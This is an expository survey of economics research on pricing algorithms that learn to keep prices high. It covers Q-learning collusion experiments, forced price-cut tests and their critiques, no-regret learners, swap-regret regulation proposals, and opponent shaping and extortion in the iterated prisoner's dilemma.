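Once the algorithms settle, they stop changing their prices, so Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut. They started from the prices on which a pair had settled and made one algorithm charge less for a single round. The rival had no advance information about the cut, so it charged its usual price in that round. From the next round on, both algorithms followed their learned policies. Calvano and colleagues tracked the prices until they settled again, then compared the discounted profit of the algorithm that had cut its price with what it would have earned without the cut.

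In the runs where both firms had settled on 1.78, the most common shared price, the rival drops its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, one round after the forced cut, whether that cut was deep or shallow. The cheater also changes its price, raising it if the cut was deep and lowering it further if the cut was shallow, so that on average it charges slightly more than its rival. Both prices then climb back. Most punishments are over after five to seven rounds, by which time the cheater has lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits.

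In this market, a firm that cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.62 while its rival stays at 1.78 raises its profit by about 10 percent for one round. With a discount factor of 0.95, that round accounts for 5 percent of the firm's discounted total profit, so the cut adds only about half a percent to the total. The price war that follows costs the firm several times as much. Calvano and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of price cuts are unprofitable, and their appendix gives 94 percent for the cut that earns the most in its first round.

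When one firm cuts its price slightly, from 1.78 to 1.74, both firms charge about 1.55 a round later. This is consistent with punishment, because if prices were merely drifting back to their usual level, we would not expect them to fall further first.

The algorithms never retaliated permanently. Calvano and colleagues explain that an exploring algorithm sooner or later cuts its price by accident, and permanent retaliation would then trap both firms at low prices. The policies that survive exploration restart cooperation. In 92 percent of runs, prices eventually return to their resting level from any of the 225 situations.

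The pattern holds but is weaker in markets with more firms. With three firms, the profit gain falls to 64 percent and the average punishment lengthens from about 6 rounds to 12. With four, the profit gain is 56 percent and the average punishment lasts 18 rounds.

### Is the punishment worth carrying out?

An algorithm that cuts its price and then returns to its learned policy loses money. But that policy makes it join the price war, and a different response after the cut might be more profitable. Ruling this out with the one-step deviation principle would require testing deviations from every history, and the forced cuts all start from the resting prices.

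Calvano and colleagues closed most of this gap by calculation. Once the rival's policy is fixed, a firm's best response can be calculated exactly, so they could compare each algorithm's policy with it. In 51 percent of runs in the main setting, both algorithms best-responded in every situation that came up in settled play. Those runs had an average profit gain of 85 percent. Over all runs, the average loss from not best-responding was 0.2 percent of discounted profit.

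I think this is better evidence of deterrence than the price pattern. At prices that high, a firm could earn more in the current round by undercutting. If the high price is still a best response, undercutting must reduce the firm's later profits, and only the rival's reaction can do that. So in about half of the runs, the high price is worth charging because of how the rival would react to a price cut, even though no cut occurs in settled play.

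The punishments themselves are less well optimised. Calvano and colleagues report in their online appendix that the algorithms almost never learn a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Depending on the learning rate and the amount of exploration, both algorithms best-respond in roughly 5 to 30 percent of the 225 situations, and at least one does in roughly 15 to 45 percent. In most situations, then, neither firm chooses the price that would earn it the most. If both algorithms picked prices at random, at least one would best-respond about 13 percent of the time, so the low end of the second range, roughly 15 percent, is barely above chance.

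These threats aren't credible by the standard of subgame perfection, because the algorithms don't best-respond in every situation. But their mistakes are fairly small, losing them an average of 1.8 percent of their discounted profit across all 225 situations in the main setting. That is about half of what a forced price cut costs the cheater, so it could matter. However, a price change by one firm can lead directly to only 28 of those situations, and the average doesn't show whether the algorithms do better or worse in them than elsewhere.

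A threat can also be credible because the agent cannot back out of it. If a firm deploys the finished table without further learning, its algorithm will punish a price cut even where a milder response would earn more. But if the algorithm keeps learning and a rival keeps cutting its price, the algorithm could learn that punishing loses money and stop, as the incumbent did in the entry game.

The same algorithms also punish a rival for raising its price, even though the increase does the punisher no harm, according to a finding by Epivent and Lambin discussed in *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023). Calvano and colleagues note that permanent retaliation has this feature too, but they find it puzzling in agents that learn by trial and error. The algorithms may have learned to hold a price while both firms hold it, and to price low otherwise. That rule would give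 a firm the same reason not to cut its price as a rule that punished only cuts.

### A critique with two prices

den Boer and colleagues dispute the claim that these algorithms systematically learn to collude. They shrink the market to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. A policy now needs a response to only four situations. That leaves 16 possible policies and 256 pairs, few enough to check every pair. The only equilibria are the three that Bertrand and colleagues found for players with a shared table: always defecting, permanent retaliation and Pavlov. The last two contain a punishment.

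In 1,000 runs, 41 percent of pairs settled on Pavlov, 2.4 percent on permanent retaliation and 3.6 percent on always charging the low price. The other 53 percent settled on combinations of policies that aren't equilibria. Yet both firms charged the high price in about 75 percent of rounds, so a good part of the high pricing came from firms that weren't playing a collusive equilibrium.

den Boer and colleagues also explain why so many runs fail. Pavlov is not an equilibrium as long as the rival picks its price at random more than 29 percent of the time, which in their runs lasts until round 12,308. After that, both firms have to learn, at about the same time, to stay at the high price once they are both there. At first they get there together only when both happen to explore the high price in the same round. The probability of this is 2 percent in round 12,308 and less than 0.01 percent by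 round 40,000. If one firm learns to stay before the other does, the other undercuts it, and its estimate for staying falls again. Bertrand and colleagues' agents, which share a table, avoid this problem.

Despite the dispute, the numbers in the two papers are fairly close. About 47 percent of the two-price runs end in some kind of equilibrium, against 51 percent of Calvano and colleagues' fifteen-price runs. The comparison is loose because only the two-price figure takes off-path situations into account. The disagreement is partly about the word "systematically", which den Boer and colleagues take to mean convergence with probability one, a standard that neither market meets.

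Their second objection is that a forced cut can produce the same price pattern as collusion even when the firms aren't in a collusive equilibrium. In their example, firm 1 charges the high price unless it alone charged the low price in the last round. Firm 2 charges the high price unless firm 1 undercut it in the last round. If firm 1 is forced to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next round and return to the high price in the round after. Firm 1 loses from the cut if δ is above 0.27. This is the pattern that Calvano and colleagues describe, but the two policies are not an equilibrium.

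In this pair, only firm 1 is deterred from cutting its price, because firm 2 would retaliate. Firm 1 keeps charging the high price however often firm 2 undercuts it, so firm 2 could earn 0.368 in every round instead of 0.338 by undercutting, but it doesn't. Forcing firm 2 to cut its price would have revealed this, as would a best-response calculation. The example therefore shows that one forced cut by one firm is too little evidence. It doesn't undermine the evidence from the half of the fifteen-price runs in which both firms passed the best-response check. Den Boer and colleagues object to inferring collusion from the price pattern, and say that collusive equilibria may not sustain a substantial fraction of the high prices. They don't claim that almost all of the fifteen-price policies are non-collusive. They recommend testing permanent price changes in both directions as well as one-round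 cuts.

Another objection is that the profits from collusion come so late that they are worth almost nothing under the firms' own objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after round 165 makes up less than a thousandth of its discounted total, and the algorithms need at least 400,000 rounds to settle. In the early rounds, which do count, the algorithms price almost entirely at random. They still earn more than the competitive profit, but only because most of the 15 available prices lie above the competitive price. When den Boer and colleagues centred the prices on the competitive one, random pricing earned 22 percent less than the competitive profit.

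den Boer and colleagues add that a firm would do better to choose another algorithm. They tried Exp3, a standard method with no memory of past prices that shifts towards whichever prices have paid best. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a firm facing a Q-learner had a discounted profit gain of 0.49 if it used Q-learning too and 0.62 if it used Exp3, in which case the Q-learner's gain fell to 0.26. This is a good argument against expecting firms to adopt slow Q-learners. It doesn't tell us much about learned threats, because that comparison covers about 84,500 rounds, and at the end of them the Q-learner still picks 71 percent of its prices at random. Exp3 beat an opponent that had not yet learned to punish.

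### Markets where threats can't work

If threats of punishment keep prices high, prices should fall when such threats are impossible or pointless. Algorithms without memory can't react to a price cut, and later punishment can't deter algorithms that maximize only the current round's profit. When Calvano and colleagues tested both cases in the original market, the profit gain fell to 16 percent at a discount factor of 0.35 and was about 18 percent for algorithms with no memory. Competitive firms could also show a gain of about 12 percent here, because the grid of allowed prices doesn't include the exact competitive price and they might round up.

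This is close to the entry game's test for deterrence, which changes only the other agent's response, but Calvano and colleagues retrained both firms from scratch and so changed more than one firm's threat. In their experiment, most of the price rise disappeared.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, however, found high prices in simulations of these two kinds, where threats can't explain them. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, attributed the difference to how the algorithms explore, and the 2023 paper develops the point with new simulations. Two firms sell identical products, which cost them 1 per unit, to customers who will pay up to 2. Memoryless algorithms that explored at random almost always ended up charging about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Algorithms that started with very high value estimates and didn't explore at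 random ended up charging much more.

Calvano and colleagues then forced price cuts on both kinds of algorithm. Patient algorithms that had a memory and had explored at random punished the cuts. Algorithms with optimistic starting estimates did not punish them, whether they had no memory or put almost no weight on the future. Because the forced-cut test can come back negative, a positive result is more informative. The 2023 paper answers Asker and colleagues but does not address den Boer and colleagues' example of the half-deterred pair.

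But random exploration and patience don't guarantee that threats hold prices up. In one variant of the original experiment, a third firm enters and leaves the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. Profit gains in these markets are 58 and 57 percent, according to the appendix. But the other firms respond to a forced price cut by lowering their own prices less than 1 percent, and the cut is profitable in more than half of cases. The learners are the same as in the original experiment, with the same memory and discount factor, and most of their high pricing survives without effective punishment. Calvano and colleagues attribute the weak punishments to a larger table and a less predictable market, which both make learning harder, and learning is presumably harder still in real markets.

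### What happens with a new partner

Since learning takes so long, a firm would probably train its algorithm in a simulator before using it. The rival it meets in the market won't be the one it trained with. The threat will still work only if the new rival can anticipate the punishment, and so far each algorithm has learned about the other's punishments only by being punished.

Calvano and colleagues took algorithms that had already settled in the main setting and paired them with new partners. They switched off exploration but let the algorithms keep updating their estimates. The profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then climbed again. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs took, with a somewhat lower profit gain.

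Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, made the test stricter by freezing the policies. They trained pairs of Q-learners, which had 20 available prices, at several levels of production cost, and the pairs had profit gains of 70 to 87 percent. They then paired one policy from each of two runs that differed only in their random numbers, beginning from a random starting point. On average, profits fell to the competitive level and stayed there.

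In another version, the new rival also had a different production cost from the old one. The gain then fell by 72 percent on average, a smaller drop than before, but most of the remaining gain went to the firm with the lower cost, so it is only weak evidence that the two firms were cooperating. When the algorithms went on learning, the gain became fairly high again, but this took so many rounds that Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt a firm could wait for it.

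The policies fail to transfer because there are many ways to punish a price cut. Eschenbaum and colleagues show two pairs of algorithms that had settled on the same high price but responded to the same forced price cut with different sequences of prices. Each algorithm had learned its own partner's sequence, including the signals that lead back to high prices. When a new partner tries to return to high prices, the policy may treat this as another departure and respond with another low price. The threats are still in the tables, and the algorithms may well be carrying them out, but they don't deter the new partner because it never had a chance to learn what triggers them or how to end them.

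Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand firms' pricing algorithms and test them in a simulated market, which they can't do with human managers. But a colluding algorithm could look competitive when paired with a new opponent, so an authority would have to test the actual rivals together or find a method that needs only one of them.

### Retraining one side

Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, proposes such a method, which is to retrain one algorithm while its rival's policy stays fixed and see whether it finds a more profitable policy. Courthoud reports that it does if the two had been colluding, because it learns to exploit the rival's cooperation, but not if they had been competing. The policy it learns is more complicated than a single price cut, since the algorithm can take account of how the rival reacts.

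Requiring firms to retrain their algorithms would be expensive, and all rivals would have to keep theirs unchanged during the retraining. Courthoud therefore also describes a version that uses one firm's own records. The algorithm trains on its most recent prices and profits, which reflect how the rival currently behaves. Presumably the records must include some departures from the usual prices, since otherwise they wouldn't show how the rival responds to one.

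Courthoud wants a test based on behaviour mainly because the obvious alternative, restricting which prices an algorithm can use, fails. For simple markets like this one, the economist Joseph Harrington had suggested banning algorithms that base their prices on a rival's past prices, since an algorithm that can't see a price cut can't punish it. Courthoud trained Q-learners that could see only their own past prices, and they still learned to keep prices high. After cutting its price, such an algorithm punishes itself by charging low prices for a while before it returns to the high one.

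Deterrence requires that somebody else would respond, so self-punishment doesn't count. A blind rival's prices don't depend on what the other firm does, so the best response to it is whatever price earns the most in the current round. An algorithm that holds back from cutting its price against a blind rival is making a mistake, and a retrained copy should easily find the better policy. Eschenbaum and colleagues tried the same restriction and found that high prices, where they arose, carried over to new partners almost unchanged. That makes sense if the policies never depended on the partner.

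It is harder to predict what retraining would find against a rival that watches for price cuts and punishes them. If the threat works perfectly, charging the high price is already the best response, so there is nothing to exploit. Calvano and colleagues calculate that this is true in about half of their runs, and that the possible improvement in the others averages around 0.4 percent of discounted profit. Retraining would therefore catch firms whose threats are faulty or absent but miss those whose threats work best, because they would look the same as firms that are competing.

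Considering the price level along with the test result would solve part of this problem. If prices are well above the competitive level and a thoroughly retrained algorithm can't improve on them, the rival's response must be making price cuts unprofitable. If prices are high and retraining does find something better, the firm could have earned more, and something other than an effective threat kept its price high. Both conclusions require knowing roughly what the competitive price is. It can be calculated in the simulations, but in a real market it has to be worked out from estimates of costs and demand.

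## Can high prices arise without any threat?

A high price may earn a seller as much as a low one even if its rival never responds to the seller's prices. This can happen when the rival's price is random, because the seller can't be sure of undercutting it. But if the rival charges the same high price every round and undercutting it still isn't profitable, the reason must be the rival's later response.

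*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that two sellers can keep prices high without threats. One seller draws its price from the same distribution in every round, while the other uses a learning algorithm with a no-regret guarantee.

### Learning without regret

A seller's regret is how much more per round it would have earned by always charging the best single price, given the prices its rival actually charged. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret shrinks to zero or below over time, whatever the rival does. Exponential weights, a standard example, calculates after each round what every price would have earned and shifts probability towards the prices with the highest totals. A bound in Hartline (2026), *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, implies that with 100 possible prices and at most 1 to earn per round, its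 expected regret is at most about 0.014 after 100,000 rounds.

No-swap-regret is a stricter guarantee, which applies the same comparison separately to each price the seller used. Suppose a rival alternates between charging 1 and 0.50, and the cheaper seller makes the only sale in each round. A seller with no costs charges 0.99 when the rival charges 1, and 0.60 when the rival charges 0.50. It earns 0.495 a round on average. No single price in whole hundredths would have earned more, so it has no regret. But it has a swap regret of 0.245 a round, because it would have earned that much more on average by charging 0.49 every time it charged 0.60, winning the rounds it lost.

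Both measures count what a price cut would have earned in the same round and ignore how the rival would have responded later. A seller that avoids undercutting for fear of retaliation therefore builds up regret. An algorithm with either guarantee can't keep passing up an immediately profitable price cut, however severe the punishment would be.

If both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms, prices become competitive. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove the same for exponential weights and similar algorithms that rarely pick a price with a clearly worse record. Some other no-regret algorithms can keep prices high, although *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites a proof that prices approach the competitive level as the number of sellers grows.

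### A seller that never reacts

Suppose all buyers will pay up to 1 and choose the cheaper seller, and neither seller has any costs. The static seller draws its price so that it exceeds p with probability c/p, for every p between c and 1. It charges exactly 1 with probability c.

If the learner charges a price p in that range, it makes the sale with probability c/p and earns

p × c/p = c

on average. It earns less by charging below c. Every price from c to just below 1 is equally good, so it may as well charge just below 1.

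The static seller then makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price. The density of its prices is c/p², so it earns on average

∫ p × (c/p²) dp = c ln(1/c),

with the integral running from c to 1. This is greatest at c = 1/e, or about 0.37, where each seller earns 1/e. Buyers pay 2/e, or about 0.74. If the sellers met only once and had to price in hundredths, no equilibrium would include a price above 0.02.

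The calculation agrees closely with the paper's construction, which uses a grid of prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues have no formula for the best distribution on a grid, so they compute it numerically. With 100 prices, each seller earns about 0.364, and the learner is indifferent between all prices from 0.36 to 0.98. They then move a tiny probability to 0.99, which makes 0.98 the learner's only best price.

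Prices also stay high when the static seller uses a much cruder strategy. If it picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the learner earns p(1 − p) by charging p, so it charges 1/2 and earns 1/4. The static seller earns 1/8, and buyers pay 0.375 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay well above the competitive level if the learner's rival uses any policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing. Their proofs guarantee a much smaller fraction of the monopoly price than the examples here reach.

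The learner shares in the profits. To earn v a round on average, its rival must charge at least v/2 in at least a fraction v/2 of rounds. If the learner had charged v/2 throughout, it would have made at least half the sales in those rounds and earned at least v²/8 a round on average. Its no-regret guarantee means that the learner earns at least about that much.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues mainly describe a market in which the learner enters first and its rival then looks for a profitable policy. But if the learner has the no-swap-regret guarantee, the pair of algorithms is also an equilibrium when both sellers choose at the same time, except that switching algorithms might bring a gain that shrinks to zero per round. The learner can't do better than best-respond to the rival's fixed distribution of prices, and the rival can't do better than the best fixed distribution, even by reacting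 to the learner's prices. This doesn't hold for every no-regret learner, because a rival can exploit some of them by changing its prices over time.

### Is it collusion?

The learner charges 0.98 because a lower price would earn it no more in the same round, not because anything deters it. The static seller could charge 0.97 and earn 0.97 a round instead of about 0.37, but if it kept doing so, the learner would find that lower prices had started to earn more and would lower its own price too. This potential response holds the static seller back, and it is credible because lowering the price would be in the learner's interest. Neither algorithm contains an explicit punishment, but ordinary learning has a similar effect on the static seller.

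Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases. Hartline objected in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (February 2026) that collusion requires both sellers to be complicit. Hartline counts prices as competitive only if they could arise in an equilibrium of the one-round game. By that standard, the static seller behaves non-competitively, while the learner does what any good pricing algorithm would do against a fixed distribution of prices. A reasonable definition of collusion must leave each seller a way not to collude, and the learner has no more competitive option.

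The two sides agree on the mathematics, and buyers pay 0.74 under either description, but the choice of description matters for deciding who is responsible. Calling the outcome collusion would implicate a seller whose algorithm would help produce competitive prices if its rival used one like it. Hartline's description puts the responsibility on the static seller. That seems right, but it is hard to enforce because, as Hartline points out, a regulator may be unable to tell a seller that manipulates the market from one that sets prices without trying to optimise them. Hartline concludes that rules would have to cover both. Neither description settles whether the conduct is illegal, because the Sherman Act, the main US statute on collusion, is usually read as requiring an express agreement.

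### High prices by mistake

Two learners can also keep prices high because their errors are correlated. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this spontaneous coupling. They study a prisoner's dilemma in which two players start with $2 each and decide whether to invest it in a common pool, which is multiplied by g and split equally. With g = 1.8, each player gets $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other player $3.80.

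Banchio and Mantegazza let two Q-learners play this game with no memory of past moves, so neither can retaliate. Leaving aside the value of later rounds, each learner comes to value investing at about 3.6 while both invest. By experimenting occasionally, it learns that keeping the money earns 3.8, and eventually one of them switches. The other now loses by investing, so its estimate for investing falls and it switches too. Both then earn 2 a round, and their estimates for keeping the money drop quickly. Their estimates for investing barely change, because they now invest only when exploring. Before long investing looks better again, and both return to it. They rarely make different choices for long enough to learn how badly investing does against a player who keeps the money.

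For learners that start with identical estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this partial cooperation can last if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

With g = 1.8 the threshold is two thirds, far above the 10 percent or less usual in such studies. With g = 1.2 it is 18 percent. The problem disappears if the learners update their estimates for both actions every round, using what the action they didn't take would have earned. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) gives a different account, in which random drift, not cycles, keeps prices high for a while before they eventually fall.

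Sellers can make a related mistake when they estimate demand. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, simulate two sellers that ignore each other's prices. A seller's average demand is 2.5 − p + 0.4q, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. The competitive price is about 1.56, and the price that maximises joint revenue is about 2.08. If the two prices happen to rise and fall together, each seller sees its demand fall by only 0.6 for each unit it adds to its price, when the true effect is 1. Its best price then appears to be 2.08. If the sellers instead vary their prices independently, the prices are no longer correlated and each seller can estimate the true effect.

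Wu and Zeevi prove that prices become competitive if sellers keep experimenting enough. If sellers reduce their experiments too quickly, prices can settle at many different levels, depending on chance. But a seller that includes its rival's price in its model earns more than one that doesn't, so ignoring the rival is not a reliable way to raise profits.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a 1974 result by Rothschild that a seller with no rivals who doesn't know the demand for its product may settle on the wrong price permanently, even if it experiments optimally.

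### What a forced price cut would show

These explanations make different predictions about a forced price cut, the test that Calvano and colleagues used on their Q-learners.

| Why prices are high | Cut lasting one round | Cut that continues |
|---|---|---|
| The rival punishes cuts | The rival's price drops and the cut loses money | The rival has to keep its price low for the cut to stay unprofitable |
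| One static seller and one learner; the static seller cuts | The learner's price hardly moves and the cut pays | The learner follows and the cut stops paying |
| The same pair; the learner cuts | The static seller doesn't react and the learner earns about the same | No change |
| Coupled errors | The rival often doesn't react and the cut pays | The rival's estimates change until it cuts too |
| Both sellers have stopped learning and ignore each other's prices | No reaction, and an undercut that they had missed pays | No change |

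Coupled errors are the easiest to confuse with punishment. In another example from Banchio and Mantegazza, two firms charge either 0.50 or 2. Each earns 1 if both charge 2 and 0.625 if both charge 0.50. If only one firm charges 0.50, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Suppose both firms charge 2, estimate that charging 2 earns 1 and charging 0.50 earns 0.625, and have a learning rate of 0.1. If one firm cuts its price for one round, its rival's estimate for charging 2 falls to 0.9, so the rival keeps charging 2. After five rounds of cuts, the estimate is 0.59, below 0.625, and the rival switches to 0.50. This looks like retaliation, although the rival has no memory of anyone's prices. A single cut could have been enough if the rival's two estimates had started nearly equal. The test is more reliable if the experimenter repeats it at different times and checks whether the rival's policy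 depends on past prices.

Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, list nine peer-reviewed studies of sellers that learn by reinforcement. Six of the studies forced price changes, and three of those found clear punishment. All three used tables of value estimates, and one found punishment only when the sellers had few prices to choose from. Evidence of punishment is weaker for neural networks. In one study, the networks barely reacted to forced price cuts, which made almost no difference to profits. Pai and colleagues conclude that researchers have been too quick to treat high prices as collusion.

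A regulator who looks only for punishment would miss most of the cases in the table, and removing punishments wouldn't help in those cases. Sivachandran and Paleja base their intervention on the claim that when Q-learners reach a collusive outcome, their policies contain an implicit system of punishments. Banchio and Mantegazza's memoryless learners are a counterexample if "collusive" means only that high prices last at buyers' expense.

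### Regulating by regret

Hartline's review proposes that regulators check for swap regret instead. A seller would count as competitive if its swap regret shrinks towards zero. Regulators could estimate this regret from sales data without seeing the seller's code.

In the worked example, the learner passes. The static seller fails badly, because it earns about 0.37 a round and could have earned about 0.97 by pricing just below the learner. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners should fail too, because cutting their usual price would have raised their profit in the same round. The measure doesn't distinguish deterrence from a mistake, but this doesn't matter, because it counts high prices caused by either as non-competitive.

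The check is less reliable when a seller's costs are unknown, because the regulator then has to assume the cost that makes the seller's regret smallest. The static seller still fails, because its regret is at least 1 − 2/e, or about 0.26, whatever its costs are. But the two firms that both charge 2 would pass. Their regret is 0.25 a round at their true cost of zero and would be zero if each unit cost them 0.125. Hartline reports false negatives of this kind in simulations with Q-learners.

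The check also needs data on prices the seller doesn't usually charge. In the version Hartline presents, the seller must try every price with some minimum probability, and halving that probability quadruples the number of rounds the regulator needs. A seller that has stopped exploring therefore can't be checked this way.

Some lawmakers have instead tried to stop algorithms from exchanging information, even implicitly through prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that preventing this exchange conflicts with competitive learning. They cite measures enacted in California and New York in 2025 and a bill in the US Senate.

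They illustrate the conflict with a learner that chooses among three actions. The actions' payoffs are 1/2, −1 and 0 in the first half of the rounds and −1, 1 and 0 in the second half, so no single action earns more than 0 in total. A no-swap-regret learner has to play the first action in all but a negligible share of the first-half rounds, because it can't know that the payoffs will change. In the second half, it can keep playing that action for at most half of the rounds before swap regret builds up. Then it must switch to the second action, whose payoff is now 1. Overall it earns at least 1/4 a round, which it could not do without using information from the changing payoffs.

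Hartline and colleagues prove that something similar can happen when the payoffs change only because another algorithm is learning. They acknowledge that their construction is a worst case that may not resemble ordinary markets. Still, a blanket ban on implicit information exchange would also rule out algorithms that pass the swap-regret check. They recommend exempting algorithms that pass such statistical tests and looking more closely at sellers that share a pricing vendor or pool sensitive data.

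## How does pressure to extort turn into cooperation?

In the pricing example with one static seller, that seller profited by choosing prices based on how its rival's learning algorithm would adjust to them. Choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns or adapts is called opponent shaping. Researchers have studied it mostly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two ordinary learners usually end up defecting. An agent that shapes an ordinary learner can exploit it, but two agents that try to shape each other often end up cooperating, even though each pursues only its own reward.

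### Anticipating the other agent's next step

This line of work began with LOLA, a method that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected rewards, which depend on their policy parameters θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary learner treats θ₂ as fixed and moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁. A LOLA agent tries to raise the reward it will get after agent 2 has taken one ordinary learning step:

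V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

and η is agent 2's learning rate. If each agent has a single parameter and the steps are small, LOLA moves θ₁ in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

The first part is ordinary learning. In the extra term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much agent 1 gains if agent 2's parameter rises, and the last factor is how much a change in agent 1's policy pushes agent 2 to raise that parameter.

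A small example shows what the extra term does. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability y in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability x if agent 2 cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their average rewards are

V₁ = 1 + 4y − xy − xy²

V₂ = 1 − y + 4xy − xy².

At x = y = 1/2, raising x changes V₁ at a rate of −0.75, so an ordinary learner would reciprocate less. But agent 1 gains at a rate of 3 when y rises, and raising x increases agent 2's incentive to cooperate, also at a rate of 3. If η is 0.2, the extra term is 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.8, which brings the total to +1.05, so the LOLA agent reciprocates more.

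Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat in 81 percent of cases. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the learner −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more. An agent that anticipated LOLA's own update got −1.17 against a LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 it could have got with plain LOLA.

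In one game, two agents collect coloured coins, and each is hurt when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents that knew each other's policy parameters picked up their own colour about 80 percent of the time. This fell to about 60 percent when they had to estimate the other's policy from its behaviour, compared with the 50 percent expected from collecting coins indiscriminately.

### A policy that makes giving in worthwhile

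Extortion is a harsher form of shaping. In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed mathematically that some fixed policies force a chosen relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. An extortion policy makes its user's surplus a multiple of the other player's, where surplus is the amount by which a player's average score exceeds the 1 that each gets from mutual defection.

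The policy below has an extortion factor of 3. The first letter is the extorter's last move and the second is the victim's, with C for cooperating and D for defecting.

| Last round | Extorter now cooperates with probability | Change from its last move | Extorter's surplus minus 3 × victim's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| CD | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| DC | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
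| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows the change from the extorter's last move, counted as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected, to its new probability of cooperating. These changes must average zero over a long game, because the extorter's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. Every entry in the last column is 26 times the entry beside it, so the last column must also average zero. The extorter's average surplus is therefore three times the victim's, however the victim plays.

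If the victim always cooperates, the game moves between CC and DC. The extorter leaves CC with probability 2/13 and leaves DC with probability 7/26, so the game spends 7/11 of its rounds in CC and 4/11 in DC. The extorter averages

3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11 ≈ 3.73,

and the victim averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11 ≈ 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11.

The victim can't do better than this. Because the scores have a fixed relation, the victim's average is always a quarter of the joint total plus one half, so it earns most when the joint total is highest. Mutual cooperation is worth 6 jointly, a lone defection 5 and mutual defection 2. By the averaging argument, each round in which the victim alone defects must come with 13/7 rounds in which the extorter alone defects, and both kinds of round replace rounds of mutual cooperation. The joint total is therefore highest if the victim never defects.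 If the victim always defects, the game gets stuck in mutual defection, because the extorter never cooperates after a round in which both defect, and each player gets 1.

A higher extortion factor raises the extorter's score towards a limit of 13/3, but it also lowers the victim's best score towards 1, where the victim gains nothing by cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated victims that improved their own scores in small steps against an extorter with a factor of 5. All of the victims ended up cooperating fully, scoring about 1.59 to the extorter's 3.94, although Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens.

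Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with a factor of 1. Bargaining over the factor resembles the ultimatum game. A victim that refuses a factor of 3 and defects forever loses 0.91 a round, while the extorter loses 2.73. Refusing could be worthwhile if the extorter might then settle for a fairer factor. If the extorter's policy is fixed, refusing only lowers the victim's payoff.

People sometimes give in to extortion too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which human subjects played against computer programs. More than half of the extortionate programs ended with a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortion did better than a generous policy when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer.

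### When two extorters meet

Two players that both use the factor-3 policy can't each have three times the other's surplus unless both surpluses are zero, so they end up in mutual defection and get 1 each. If one of them starts cooperating occasionally after mutual defection while the other goes on extorting, the joint total rises above 2. The extorting player's surplus is still three times the other's, so both players now score above 1. Each player therefore gains by giving in a little, and if both are learning, both have a reason to move towards cooperation. This explains why the first step is towards cooperation, but it doesn't show where learning will end up.

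Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) traced the whole path from extortion to cooperation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. In each round of their game, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner gets −1. Their naive agents update after every episode (one complete repeated game) and treat the other player's policy as fixed. Their learning-aware agents use data from many episodes, so they can detect how their play changes a naive agent's later policy.

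The learning-aware agents first learned to extort naive ones, even if they started out always defecting. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, they became cooperative. In the third experiment, every agent trained against both naive and learning-aware agents, and cooperation emerged from the start. A group of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other.

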